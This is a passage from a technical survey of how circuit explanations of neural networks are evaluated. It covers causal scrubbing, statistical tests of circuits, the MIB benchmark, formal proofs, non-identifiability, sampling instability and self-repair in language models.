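A faithfulness score depends only on which parts are listed, so a researcher who lists the right parts but gets the role of every one wrong will still score well. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to test the roles too, by making every replacement that should be harmless if the hypothesis is correct.

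In one of its examples, the input is three numbers, and components A, B and C feed into D. The hypothesis is that A reports whether the first number is above 3, B does the same for the second number, D reports whether either is true, and C doesn't matter. The test then works roughly like this:

1. Pick an input, such as (5, 6, 7).
2. To compute A, switch to a random input that gives the same answer to A's supposed question. (8, 0, 4) will do, because 8 is also above 3.
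3. Randomise the second and third numbers that A receives, since the hypothesis says that A ignores them.
4. Do the same for B with a different random input, and take C from any input at all.
5. Run D on this mixture, and compare the model's average performance over many such runs with its normal performance.

In a deeper network, the procedure repeats these replacements at every level back to the input. The researchers tried it on a small transformer that checks whether a string of parentheses is balanced. On their scale, 100 per cent is the normal loss and 0 per cent is the loss with randomly shuffled labels. Hypotheses that explained only some of the important heads in detail scored 88 and 84 per cent. A hypothesis that explained all of them scored 72 per cent, in runs that mixed activations from up to 51 inputs. More specific hypotheses allow more replacements, so they can fail in more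 ways.

The usual account of induction heads is that they find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. In a two-layer model, this account recovered only 35 per cent of the performance. It recovered 86 per cent after the researchers revised it to let the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one, include some other routes for information, and treat three earlier heads as a special case. Ordinary ablation would have shown that the induction heads matter, but probably not that the usual account of them was so incomplete.

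A false hypothesis can still pass causal scrubbing. If two features always occur together in the data, the test cannot distinguish which one a part detects. An account that leaves out opposing components, such as GPT-2's negative name movers, can also score too well, because scrambling those components may improve performance and offset damage elsewhere.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the authors, later wrote that the main contribution was negative results about interpretability, which persuaded the team to leave the field. He thinks few people adopted the method partly because it makes their explanations look bad, and he thinks those explanations are bad. He also doubts that anyone has ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that isn't a toy. Someone replied that explanations of networks trained on modular arithmetic held up quite well, but those networks are toys too, so this doesn't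 contradict him. Recovering 86 per cent of the performance also doesn't mean that 86 per cent of the mechanism has been understood.

### Is the circuit better than a random one?

A percentage is hard to interpret without a comparison. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) provides comparisons through statistical tests. A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis and rejects it if the data would be very unlikely if the hypothesis were true. The paper uses a cut-off of 5 per cent.

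In their three strict tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to do better than each other on a random input. The chance that the circuit does better is within 0.1 of one half.
- **Independence:** after the experimenter removes the circuit, the score of what remains is statistically independent of the full model's score.
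- **Minimality:** removing a given connection from the circuit changes the score more than removing a useless connection would, at least 90 per cent of the time. To get connections that are presumably useless, the researchers add random paths to the circuit.

They tested six circuits. Two come from transformers compiled from programs, one that reverses a sequence and one that computes the proportion of "x". The induction circuit and a circuit that predicts variable names in Python documentation come from small transformers. The other two, from GPT-2 small, are the circuit for choosing between names and one that completes phrases like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

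| Test | Two compiled circuits | Induction | Python documentation | Choosing a name | Later year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Both pass | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Independence | Both pass | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Minimality | Both pass | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |

Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data did not refute the ideal. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests fail to catch a bad circuit. The equivalence test also doesn't take into account the size of the errors. A circuit that is far too strong on half the inputs and far too weak on the other half would pass, while one that is always slightly too weak would fail.

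The minimality failures are also less clear than they look. The test removes one connection at a time, so it would reject the backup in our toy model. The name circuit includes eight backup heads by design, which may be partly why it fails. Still, Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the connections in GPT-2's name circuit, and about half of those in its year circuit, with little loss of faithfulness.

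Two less strict tests compare a circuit with random ones. Both GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections. The induction and Python circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 30 per cent. This is good evidence that the original researchers found something real. Removing any of the four circuits also did more damage than removing the same number of random connections from outside it. But when the random sets could include connections from the circuit itself, the Python circuit no longer passed.

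Shi and colleagues then found that ablating either GPT-2 circuit, by replacing its activations with those from an altered sentence, did more damage than ablating the entire model the same way. This can happen if the rest of the model lowers the score for the right answer. Suppose the intact model scores 4 and the fully ablated model scores 0. If the parts outside the circuit contribute −1, ablating only the circuit gives a score of −1, which is lower than 0. The effect disappeared when activations were set to zero instead. Shi and colleagues conclude that a circuit can't be judged only by the damage from removing it.

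### A common benchmark

Circuits can be scored in many ways, so a new search method can easily look better than an old one. *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) fixes most of the evaluation choices in advance. Its circuit track covers four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and four tasks: choosing a name, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Every input comes with a fixed altered version. Final scores come from a private test set, which for the name task contains names and objects that never appear in the public data.

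They define faithfulness as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference between the correct answer and the answer to the altered input, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A method has to supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the connections upwards. The benchmark draws a curve of f against circuit size and takes two measurements from it:

- **CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio)** is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
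- **CMD (integrated circuit-model distance)** is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Zero is best.

If f were 1 at every size, CPR would be 1 and CMD would be 0. If f were 2 at every size, CPR would rise to 2, but CMD would be 1, the same as for circuits that do nothing. CMD is more relevant to what the network uses, because it measures how closely the parts match the model's behavior, whereas CPR measures how much they help with the task.

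The best all-round method in the original comparison was EAP-IG-inputs, the version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients between the original and altered inputs. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report a later competition on the same benchmark. A selection of CMD scores from both shows how much depends on the model and the task:

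| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen 2.5 | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 | Colours, Llama 3.1 | Hard science, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Patching every connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Stable connections (2025) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – |

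The last method recomputes the attribution scores on many resamples of the data and drops connections whose scores keep changing sign. It also strikes a balance between connections that help and those that hinder. It was among the best methods on several tasks but did badly on the colour questions with Llama.

A different entry, which averages the scores from four methods, got most of the highest CPR scores. On the name task in GPT-2, it reached 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs. Its CMD there was 0.03, which must come from different circuits, since an average f of 2.43 implies a CMD of at least 1.43. So the circuits that do best on the task are not the ones that behave most like GPT-2. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner.

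The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit for the name task, which lets Mueller and colleagues measure how well each method ranks the true connections above the others. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method reached 0.81 and EAP-IG-inputs 0.71. Patching every connection separately, which measures each effect exactly, scored only 0.28. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they had to run it on fewer examples, and because separate effects may not predict what happens when many connections are removed at once. So a method can come close to a perfect CMD in a real language model and still misrank some connections in a model whose circuit is known.

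Results from 2026 are harder to rank, because each paper compares different methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that relevance patching has the best CMD on three of five Llama tasks and the second best on the other two. *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026) compares its own method, JuntaLearner, with MAttr on twelve combinations of model and task. Its totals give an average CMD of about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for MAttr. MAttr has the higher CPR, but mostly because its circuits overshoot the full model. These scores come from the public test set and from circuits made of whole components, so they are not comparable with those in the table.

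None of these scores depends on what the parts of a circuit do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks test whether a method can locate a circuit, and proposes a benchmark for explaining the circuit's components.

### Proving that a circuit matches the model

All the tests so far use a finite sample of inputs, and a circuit that matches the model on an image may stop matching it if a few pixels change slightly. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead uses a verifier, a program that can prove that a network's output stays within given limits for every input in a continuous region.

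Hadad and colleagues prove two kinds of statement. The output of an input-robust circuit stays within a chosen distance δ of the full model's output for every input in small regions around a set of examples, with fixed values in place of the missing parts. The output of a patching-robust circuit stays within δ on the examples themselves, whatever values the missing parts take, as long as some input in the region could produce those values. To prove either kind, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, then use the verifier to prove a bound on the difference between their outputs.

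They tested this on image classifiers that verification researchers use as benchmarks, and compared the results with those for circuits found by sampling. For input robustness, they built 100 circuits per dataset with each method. The first two columns give the share of circuits that stayed within δ throughout the region.

| Dataset | Sampling, robust | Proof, robust | Circuit size, sampling | Circuit size, proof | Time per proven circuit |
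|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 filters | 19.2 filters | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 neurons | 15.8 neurons | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 filters | 29.6 filters | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 filters | 6.8 filters | 3 minutes |

Sampling took less than a second on average. The proven circuits are only slightly larger, so the main drawback of the guarantee is the extra time it takes. But these circuits have a few dozen parts at most, and in the patching experiments the largest averaged about 66 filters. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

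They also distinguish four meanings of "minimal", using a toy network with six components and two binary inputs. The components compute x2, x1, x1, x1 ⊕ x2, x1 ⊕ x2 and 0, where ⊕ is exclusive or. The network combines all six with ⊕, and the duplicates cancel, so the output is x2.

| Kind of minimal | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks the circuit | Components 1 to 5 |
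| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | Components 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | Components 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | Component 1 |

The locally minimal circuit computes x2 ⊕ x1 ⊕ x1. Removing any one component makes the output wrong, but removing both copies of x1 together leaves it correct, just as deleting both hidden units of the XOR network restored its output on (1, 1). A search that removes one component at a time would stop at three components, even though one is enough.

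The circuit made of components 2 and 4 shows a different problem. It also computes x2, as x1 ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2), and no smaller part of it does. But it shares no components with the smallest circuit.

Hadad and colleagues prove that a greedy search reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. They also show that requiring both kinds of robustness can guarantee this property, provided that any mixture of activations from two inputs in the region could itself occur. This proviso is demanding because the activations in one layer normally determine those in the next.

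The smallest faithful circuit can be found using blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. It is the smallest set of components that includes a member of every blocking set. The experiments covered only blocking sets of up to three components, which gives a lower limit on the circuit's size. Some of the greedy circuits matched this limit, so no smaller faithful circuits could exist in those cases.

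### On which inputs?

Even a proof covers only the regions that the researcher chose. In the XOR network from earlier, where h1 counts the ones and h2 corrects the count, suppose we test only (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). On these inputs h2 is always 0, so zero, mean and resample ablation all leave it unchanged. The circuit with h1 alone reproduces every output exactly. It is complete, because removing h1 makes both the circuit and the network output 0, and minimal, because it has only one hidden unit. We could prove all this by checking the three inputs.

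On the fourth input, (1, 1), the circuit returns 2 and the network returns 0. The circuit correctly explains what the network does on the first three inputs, but someone who took it to explain the whole network would think the network computes OR. Similarly, the GPT-2 circuit explains how the model chooses a name in sentences built from 15 templates. A better score on those templates would not show whether GPT-2 uses the same heads to choose a name in a news article.

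## Is there only one subnetwork that explains a behaviour?

Deleting any of the six weights in the hand-built XOR network makes at least one of the four answers wrong, and deleting more weights never fixes this, so the only subnetwork that computes XOR is the whole network. A trained network usually has more weights than its task needs, in which case many subnetworks may pass the same tests.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would single out one value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* applies this idea to explanations of neural networks and checks whether only one explanation passes the usual tests. In the small networks it examines, more than one almost always passes.

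### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Researchers trained a network to compute XOR. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, which made it small enough for them to test every possible circuit. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 gave the right answer every time.

They then looked for ways to read each of these circuits as a set of logic gates, such as AND and OR. The search goes from the inputs towards the output:

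1. Take a neuron whose inputs already have a meaning of 0 or 1.
2. List the combinations of those values that occur, and the neuron's activation for each.
3. Find every way to divide the activations into low and high, and note which gate each division corresponds to.
4. If several gates fit, follow each one as a separate reading. If none fits, abandon the reading.

The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 in total. These counts exclude readings in which several neurons jointly represent one value.

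The researchers also started from the algorithm, trying to match the variables in each of two candidate algorithms for XOR to every possible set of neurons. They counted a match as perfect if its interchange intervention accuracy was 100 per cent. Even after excluding any contained in a larger match, they found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

These totals don't tell us how much the explanations disagree. A second network of the same size, which the paper works through in more detail, has 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 readings. In one of those circuits, two neurons feed the output neuron. Call them p and q. In two of the readings, they take these values:

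| Inputs | p | q | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One of each | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output neuron can be read as computing either "not p" or "q and not p". Both readings fit all three rows, and their outputs would differ only if p and q were both 0, which never happens on an ordinary input. But the readings differ on whether the output neuron uses q. A researcher could probably settle this by forcing both neurons to 0, but the search for readings doesn't include that experiment.

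Other competing explanations barely conflict. Of the 56 formulas for XOR that the researchers tried on this network, four matched it perfectly, in a total of 12 ways. Two of the four, "A or B, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", can match the same two neurons, and they differ only in whether we call a neuron's value "A or B" or "not neither". The first formula also has two matches that place "A or B" in different neurons. These matches could really conflict, or both neurons could carry the same information.

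Larger networks had far more explanations. As the researchers widened the two hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing, and those for readings are underestimates because the researchers skipped the largest circuits. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one perfect match.

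Training a network to compute several gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then did not change significantly up to six. The researchers had expected a network with more tasks to use its neurons more efficiently, leaving fewer alternatives for each task. A language model is much larger than these networks but also performs far more tasks, so it isn't clear from these results how many explanations to expect for each of its behaviours.

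They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search all of it, so they searched only the last part, which has three layers of three neurons and an output. For this search they used the activations that real images produced there, and they found 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these works when combined with the whole of the earlier part, so the full network has at least 3,209 circuits. This shows that the problem also occurs with real images, but it is weak evidence about what happens at scale, because the part they searched is about as small as the XOR network.

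### How much does a circuit depend on the sample?

Nobody can list every subnetwork of a language model, but researchers can repeat a search on slightly different data and compare the results. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* for EAP-IG, the attribution method that averages gradients between the original and altered inputs. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three tasks: choosing a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a phrase with a later year.

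In their main design, they made 100 new datasets by bootstrapping, which means drawing examples at random from the original dataset and putting each one back before drawing the next, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts.

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits. It is the number of connections that both contain divided by the number that at least one contains. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

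| What changed | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped dataset | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Newly generated dataset | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

An index of 0.561 means that two circuits of the same size share about 72 per cent of their connections. But the bootstrapped circuits reproduced the full model poorly, disagreeing with it on 44 per cent of inputs, so they are not rival explanations in the way that the 85 perfect XOR circuits are. The last row is also hard to compare with the others, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the prompts for verb agreement. That task had circuit errors of about 75 per cent in one of the Llama models, so leaving it out may have lowered the average error.

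Some of the instability comes from the model. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each connection on each input and found that its standard deviation was often about half its average. This variation is real, because a connection can matter more for some sentences than for others. With the faster estimates from EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. The search then keeps or discards each connection, so a small change in an average score can change the circuit.

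The circuit found also depended on the experimenter's settings. For the later-year task in the instruction-tuned Llama, Méloux and colleagues changed how EAP-IG combines scores across examples and what it puts in place of the original activations. One version returned 28 connections and the other 10. The two circuits had only three connections in common, but their circuit errors were similar, at 19 and 20 per cent.

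Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from a lack of identifiability. Circuits that change from sample to sample might converge with more data or better estimates, whereas an unidentifiable circuit would remain ambiguous even with unlimited data. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under bootstrapping is above 0.8.

### Can better scoring reduce the noise?

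Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the instability to the formula that EAP-IG uses. Suppose we go from the altered input to the original in K equal steps. Let a_k be an activation after k steps, and g_k the gradient of the output measure with respect to that activation. The two scores are:

EAP-IG: (a_K − a_0) · (g_0 + g_1 + … + g_(K−1)) / K

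CEAP: g_0 · (a_1 − a_0) + g_1 · (a_2 − a_1) + … + g_(K−1) · (a_K − a_(K−1))

Conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), a new method, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the activation during that step, while EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight.

This matters when the activation changes unevenly. Suppose it stays at 0 for the first half of the path and then climbs steadily to 1. The output doesn't change until the activation passes 0.5, and then rises by as much as the activation does. Patching the activation therefore changes the output by 0.5. The gradient is 1 only during the last quarter of the path, so its average is 0.25, and EAP-IG gives a score of 0.25. With enough steps, CEAP gives 0.5. If a second activation added 0.3 to the output, EAP-IG would rank it above the first, although patching the second has less effect.

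Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, conductance always ranks the branches by the size of their patching effects, and that the EAP-IG formula does not. The proof does not cover branches that interact. In the earlier example where the output is the product of p and q, CEAP gives p the same misleading score as EAP-IG.

Researchers tested CEAP on three tasks and four models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. They drew four sets of 1,000 examples from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the circuits found with each set. The CEAP circuits overlapped with one another more than the EAP-IG circuits did, or about as much, and were about as faithful. This suggests that at least some of the disagreement between EAP-IG circuits came from the scoring.

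Wu and colleagues also studied why faithfulness varies so much between sentences. They measured how far faithfulness scores were from the ideal value of 1. On one sentence, a GPT-2 circuit of 31 connections was only 0.267 away, but some larger circuits for the same sentence were about 80 away. The score is a ratio, so, as expected, the worst scores tend to occur where the full model's preference barely changes between the original and altered inputs. The absolute gap between circuit and model tends to be smaller on those sentences. An extreme score for one sentence therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the search found the wrong circuit.

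### Different circuits, same computation

If a network can reach the same answer by several routes, a search may find a different one each time. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) investigated this by changing only how common the input words were. They used five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, because their training data is public and anyone can count how often each word occurs in it.

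The task was to copy a word from earlier in a sequence. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten distractors and then the same five words again, and the model has to predict the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by frequency and added a control condition that mixed the bands in proportion to how often the words occur in the training data. They ran ACDC on three fresh datasets per condition for each of the five models, which gave 75 circuits.

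Circuits from the same word-frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands in all five models, so the models at first seemed to treat common and rare words differently. But in the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands, so even two searches on the same kind of words returned very different circuits.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the connections that differed between conditions were specialised. They started with the connections that ACDC had selected in all five conditions and added those it had selected in only one. Specialised connections should help mainly with their own band. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by only 1 point.

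Circuits found on different datasets from the same band gave a similar result. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of connections appeared in all three circuits. Yet each circuit did about as well on the other datasets as on its own, with average ratios between 0.990 and 1.017 across the five models.

The copying itself also seems to work the same way in every band. The usual mechanism for this kind of task consists of previous token heads and induction heads, and 85 to 100 per cent of it was in the core. In the largest model, the core alone had only 14 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy. But in every model except the smallest, connections that ACDC had selected in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the missing accuracy.

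In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1 per cent accurate on more common words, while circuits found on more common words were only 71.7 per cent accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for more common words. When they repeated the experiment with verb agreement, the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models the difference was reversed.

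They also copied the residual stream at the final word from a run with words in one band into a run with words in another. The output followed the copied activations at least 94 per cent of the time in all but the smallest model. This is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than the transfer of circuits, because if a layer already holds the answer, copying its activations will change the output no matter how the model arrived at it.

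A control experiment shows that the methods can detect a real difference. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memorised word pairs after another. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules used different groups of components. For these six, the search returned circuits that differed in both their connections and what they could do.

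The result also depends on cutting individual connections. A common alternative is to keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. In the largest model, this raised the accuracy of the core by 85 percentage points. A researcher using that test would have wrongly thought the core was almost complete.

### One task, several mechanisms

The opposite mistake is to find a single circuit for a task that the model does in several ways. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately created such a case in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on a task that requires remembering which object is in which box. The circuit for the box task scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition.

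They then mixed examples of both tasks in equal numbers and ran EAP-IG once. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. It seems to be two circuits joined, since 15 per cent of its connections appeared only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the box circuit, 28 per cent in both and 2 per cent in neither. Someone who saw only the two high scores might well have thought it was a single mechanism.

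To see whether this also happens within a task, Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, the complexity or the subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants in three models. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it did worse on another variant than that variant's own circuit by more than the expected sampling variation.

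| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Remembering what is in a box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The seven pairs that transfer in neither direction are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. The 86 that transfer in only one direction are harder to interpret, because one circuit might contain the other's mechanism plus something more, or two different mechanisms might partly overlap. A circuit can lose much of its faithfulness when transferred. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position but 0.27 on the eighth.

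Continuing a repeated sequence is close to the copying task in Bayat Makou's experiment, where all nine pairs transferred in both directions, so the two studies agree where they overlap. Copying may well have one mechanism in these models, even if choosing a name has several.

Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic because circuits vary between sentence templates. They found a circuit for each of 1,000 sentences. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, with a lot of overlap within each group and almost none between them. Since the number of templates is unlimited, they argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable.

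This doesn't quite follow, because an unlimited number of templates could share a few circuits, and here there were only two groups. Low overlap also isn't enough to show that the groups use different mechanisms, as the circuits for common and rare words demonstrate. In Rai and colleagues' data, the median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer in either direction, but it was almost the same for pairs that transferred both ways (0.54) and pairs that transferred only one way (0.55), so overlap couldn't distinguish between those two.

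Rai and colleagues propose sorting the examples before looking for circuits. Their program scores every connection on each example, groups examples with similar scores, and runs the usual circuit search on each group. It separated different tasks perfectly. For the seven pairs that had failed to transfer either way, it put most examples of the two variants into different groups. The circuits for those groups showed a clear division of labour in four pairs, compared with two pairs under random grouping. For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping, so it is more useful for suggesting that a task has several mechanisms than for confirming it.

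### Telling the causes apart

Two searches can find different subnetworks because the scores are noisy, because the network has several routes to one answer, or because the examples require different mechanisms. Each cause would be expected to produce different results.

| Cause | With more data and better scores | On each other's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the estimate | The circuits converge | Any shortfall shrinks as the circuits converge |
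| Redundancy in the network | The circuits can stay different | Both circuits still work |
| Several behaviours under one name | Each group of inputs settles on its own circuit | At least one circuit fails |

Neither overlap alone nor a high faithfulness score on the search data can distinguish between them. A researcher has to repeat the search, vary the inputs and test each circuit on data from the other searches. But a failed transfer is informative only if both circuits work well on their own inputs, and many of the bootstrapped EAP-IG circuits did not.

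The causes can also occur together. In the copying experiment, noise probably decided which connections ACDC kept, but this did little harm because many others would have worked. A researcher can show redundancy directly by cutting one route in the full model and seeing whether another takes over, as GPT-2's backup name movers do. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ablated any one of their 75 circuits, accuracy fell to zero or almost zero, so the rest of the model did not contain a complete spare circuit. The alternative circuits seem to share a core and differ in the connections around it.

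### Does it matter if there are several explanations?

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* gives two answers. On the pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets us predict and control the model, even if another would do just as well. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. The paper applies this reasoning to the dispute over dormant pathways, where Wu, Geiger and colleagues could defend their method by arguing that its explanations still support prediction and manipulation.

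The other answer is that incompatible explanations can't all reveal the mechanism. Pluralism about decomposition doesn't reconcile the rival explanations of the XOR networks, because they contradict each other even though they have the same purpose and use the same kind of parts. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow them down to one in these experiments either, and the paper questions whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

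The comparison with physics is probably weaker than it looks. The two formulations of mechanics give the same predictions for every experiment, but the two readings of the output neuron give different predictions for what would happen if p and q were both 0, and we can run that experiment in a neural network. When rival explanations give different predictions, it makes sense to test them further before deciding that any of them is acceptable.

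Control is also a more demanding standard than it sounds. Wu and colleagues describe a case in which they found a circuit for encouraging plural verbs on one sentence. When they patched it on another, the model favoured singular verbs instead. An explanation that works on the prompts used to test it can give the wrong result on others.

Several circuits for the same behaviour can be compatible, however. If either of two routes can produce the answer, an explanation that includes only one is incomplete. The correct explanation includes both routes and the conditions under which each operates.

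## Does a part keep its role when its surroundings change?

When researchers disable GPT-2's name mover heads, its backup name movers take over, so a head that adds little in one run can be essential in another. Isolation and ablation both change a part's surroundings, and researchers use the results to infer what the part does in the intact network. That inference works only if the part's role doesn't change much when other parts are disabled. A claim about what a part does in general must also hold on a new task and after the weights are edited or trained further.

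### Why an important part can look useless

Researchers can measure what a part contributes to an output in two ways. The total effect of ablating a part is the change in the output when all later components recompute from the altered activations, as in an ordinary ablation. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its original activation.

In the toy model with a backup component, A supplies an output of 4, B makes up any shortfall, and Z adds nothing. Removing A therefore leaves the output unchanged, just as removing Z does, even though A supplies the whole output when the model is intact.

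| Ablated part | Direct effect | Total effect | Total effect after removing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 0 | – |
| B | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A's total effect makes it look as useless as Z, even though A supplies the whole output. B's total effect differs from Z's only after A is removed.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the total and direct effects in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated a layer by replacing its output with the one it gave on another prompt, and recorded the change in the score of the model's top prediction. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because an ablation can also damage whatever depends on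 the ablated layer.

Ablating attention layer 18, for example, made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the top prediction, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. The direct effect of layer 23 (of 32) accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in how much later layers compensated.

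The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random activations during training, so dropout can't be the cause of self-repair in that model. Wang and colleagues, who discovered the backup name movers, had suspected dropout because it could lead a network to develop backup components. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would favor networks that still work when a component fails.

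In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested whether the same thing happens after removing a single attention head from a model running on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the removed head's direct effect on that score. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

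Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. On some tokens, later components overcorrected, so removing a helpful head raised the score of the correct token. Rushing and Nanda point out that it is unclear what the "true effect" of a fully repaired head is.

They are less worried about searches for circuits, which only have to decide whether a head matters. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so a search can underestimate their effects and still include them. The search is more likely to err on borderline heads, or on a narrow task where the repair is complete.

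### Is anything taking over?

A model can show "self-repair" without any other component taking over the job of the one removed. Suppose component P adds 10 to a token's score, and a later component N always subtracts 70 per cent of whatever P adds, so the net contribution is 3. If we remove P, N has nothing to subtract, and the score falls by 3 instead of 10. By Rushing and Nanda's definition, the difference of 7 is self-repair.

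Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and trace much of it to a few neurons in the last MLP block. Each layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, but in over 40 per cent of the cases they examined for one head, a single neuron made up for a tenth of the head's direct effect. The neurons responsible differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16 per cent of tokens.

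Another cause is normalisation. Before a transformer turns the residual stream into scores, it divides the stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by less and everything that remains counts for more. Let S and S′ be the divisors before and after the ablation, and ΔD the change in the head's direct effect. If no other component comes after the head, the score changes by

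(S/S′ − 1) · score + (S/S′) · ΔD.

Suppose the score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, rather than −0.5, so a 2 per cent change in the divisor hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they consider the figure only a rough guide.

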